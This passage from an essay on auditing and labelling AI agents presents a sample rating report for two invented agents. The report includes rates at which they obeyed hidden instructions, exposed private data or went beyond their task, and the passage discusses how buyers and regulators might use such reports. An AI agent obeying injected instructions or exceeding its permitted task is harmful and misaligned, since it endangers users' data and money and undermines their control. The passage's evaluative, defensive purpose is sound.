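At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests. Only level 1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and they thought levels 3 and 4 still needed considerable research.

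The levels grade confidence in the audit, not safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. A buyer who saw "Level 3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety rating, so the level should always appear beside the finding it supports.

### A one-page report for Agents A and B

The sample report below combines all four designs. It uses the two invented agents from the RiskRubric example, with the same scores. An agent loses five points for each percentage point of its failure rate.

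| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting, with a person approving each action** | Meets the standard | Meets the standard |
| **Acting without approval** | Does not meet the standard | Meets the standard |
| Main weakness | Often goes beyond its task | None stands out |
| Obeyed hidden instructions | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) | 3.6% (2.6–4.9%) |
| Exposed private data | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) | 3.6% (2.6–4.9%) |
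| Went beyond its task | 14.0% (12.0–16.3%) | 3.6% (2.6–4.9%) |
| Excessive Agency score | 30 | 82 |
| Score on each other pillar | 90 | 82 |
| Not tested | Forged invoices | Forged invoices |
| Permissions during tests | Read and send email, use websites, make payments | The same |
| Version | A 3.1, configuration code 7F2C | B 5.0, configuration code 91DA |
| Testing | Outside laboratory, limited assurance, 1,000 runs per test | The same |
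| Tests finished | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or at the first material change | The same |
| More | Full results, and a page for changing the weights | The same |

To meet the drafting standard, an agent must stay below 5% on both hidden instructions and private data, measured at the upper end of each range. To act without approval, it must also stay below 5% on going beyond its task. The configuration code is a digital fingerprint of the model, instructions, tools and safeguards, so changing any of them produces a different code.

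**The email user** reads the first three lines. Both agents are good enough for drafting, so she opens the page for changing the weights and specifies that her agent can't send anything on its own. Agent A then leads 87 to 82, and its lower rate of exposing private data matters to her. She chooses it and leaves sending switched off. If she later tries to switch it on, the app should first show her the second line of the report.

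The invoice firm rules out Agent A at the second line, but reads the rest of the page because meeting the standard doesn't make Agent B safe enough to pay the firm's bills. If Agent B overstepped on 3.6% of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices, that would be 72 invoices a month. The real figure is probably much lower because the laboratory designed its tasks to tempt the agent, but the firm can't tell from the report how much lower.

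The firm also notices that nobody tested forged invoices. Connecting Agent B to the firm's accounting software adds a tool, so the rating no longer covers the firm's configuration. The firm therefore commissions a retest that includes 300 forged invoices. If Agent B pays none of them, the rate at which it pays forged invoices is probably below 1%. The firm starts with a low payment limit and has an accountant approve anything above it. For such a business, the report mainly narrows the choice of agents and shows what to test next.

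The shop's website needs an answer in under a second, so its software reads a machine-readable version of the report. It checks the laboratory's signature, the expiry date and the configuration code, and then uses only the second line. Agent B may complete a purchase. Agent A may browse, but a person has to confirm the order. The same limits apply to an agent with no valid report.

Even with better reporting, the shop can see the configuration code that a visiting agent presents but can't check whether that configuration is really running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) lists a way to check this among the requirements for agents that work across organisations, along with an identity that a stranger can verify. Until such checks are common, the shop should limit what even a well-rated agent can do, for example by capping the value of an order.

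### What could go wrong

A prominent verdict may stop people from reading the detail. Fund investors mostly ignored the exact ranks that Morningstar printed beside its globes, and the email user may well take "meets the standard" to mean "safe". The sample report is designed to prevent this by attaching each verdict to a use and putting the main weakness directly underneath. Nobody has tested whether that works for AI agents. Even if it doesn't, the firm and the shop's software would still use the detail, and the email user would be no worse off than with a bare grade.

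Developers may also treat the minimum as a target. Agent B only just meets the standard for acting alone, since one more failure in 1,000 runs would have pushed the upper end of its range above 5%. Its developer has little reason to reduce the failure rate further unless buyers look at the figures. Singapore's experience suggests that many sellers will stop at the lowest level they can. A low standard can still do some good, because a router with a unique password is safer than one without. Raters could raise the standard on a published schedule, as the EU resets its energy label, and keep publishing exact rates so that buyers can reward an agent that does better.

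The cost would fall hardest on small developers. If each subscriber pays $240 a year, a level 1 audit at $450,000 would take 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer with a million subscribers and 94% for a developer with 2,000. Audits of a single agent should be cheaper than audits of a leading AI company, but testing doesn't cost much less when a developer has fewer customers.

VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) acknowledges that start-ups have limited staff and money, and presents the MISSION KI standard and its free testing portal as practical help. Self-assessment is cheap, but it brings back the problem of developers grading their own work. Reusing results may be a better way to save staff time and money. Under the VDE label, a supplier can prove a component's grade once, and companies that build on the component don't have to check it again. Singapore, Germany and Finland similarly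 recognise some of each other's device labels.

A small developer could use the model company's test results on refusing harmful requests and pay only to test what it has added, such as tools, permissions and approval rules. It would still need some tests of the finished agent, because a safe model and a safe payment tool can be dangerous together. Regulators could keep those tests affordable by requiring outside testing only for agents that act without approval, and accepting a self-assessment for those that only write drafts.
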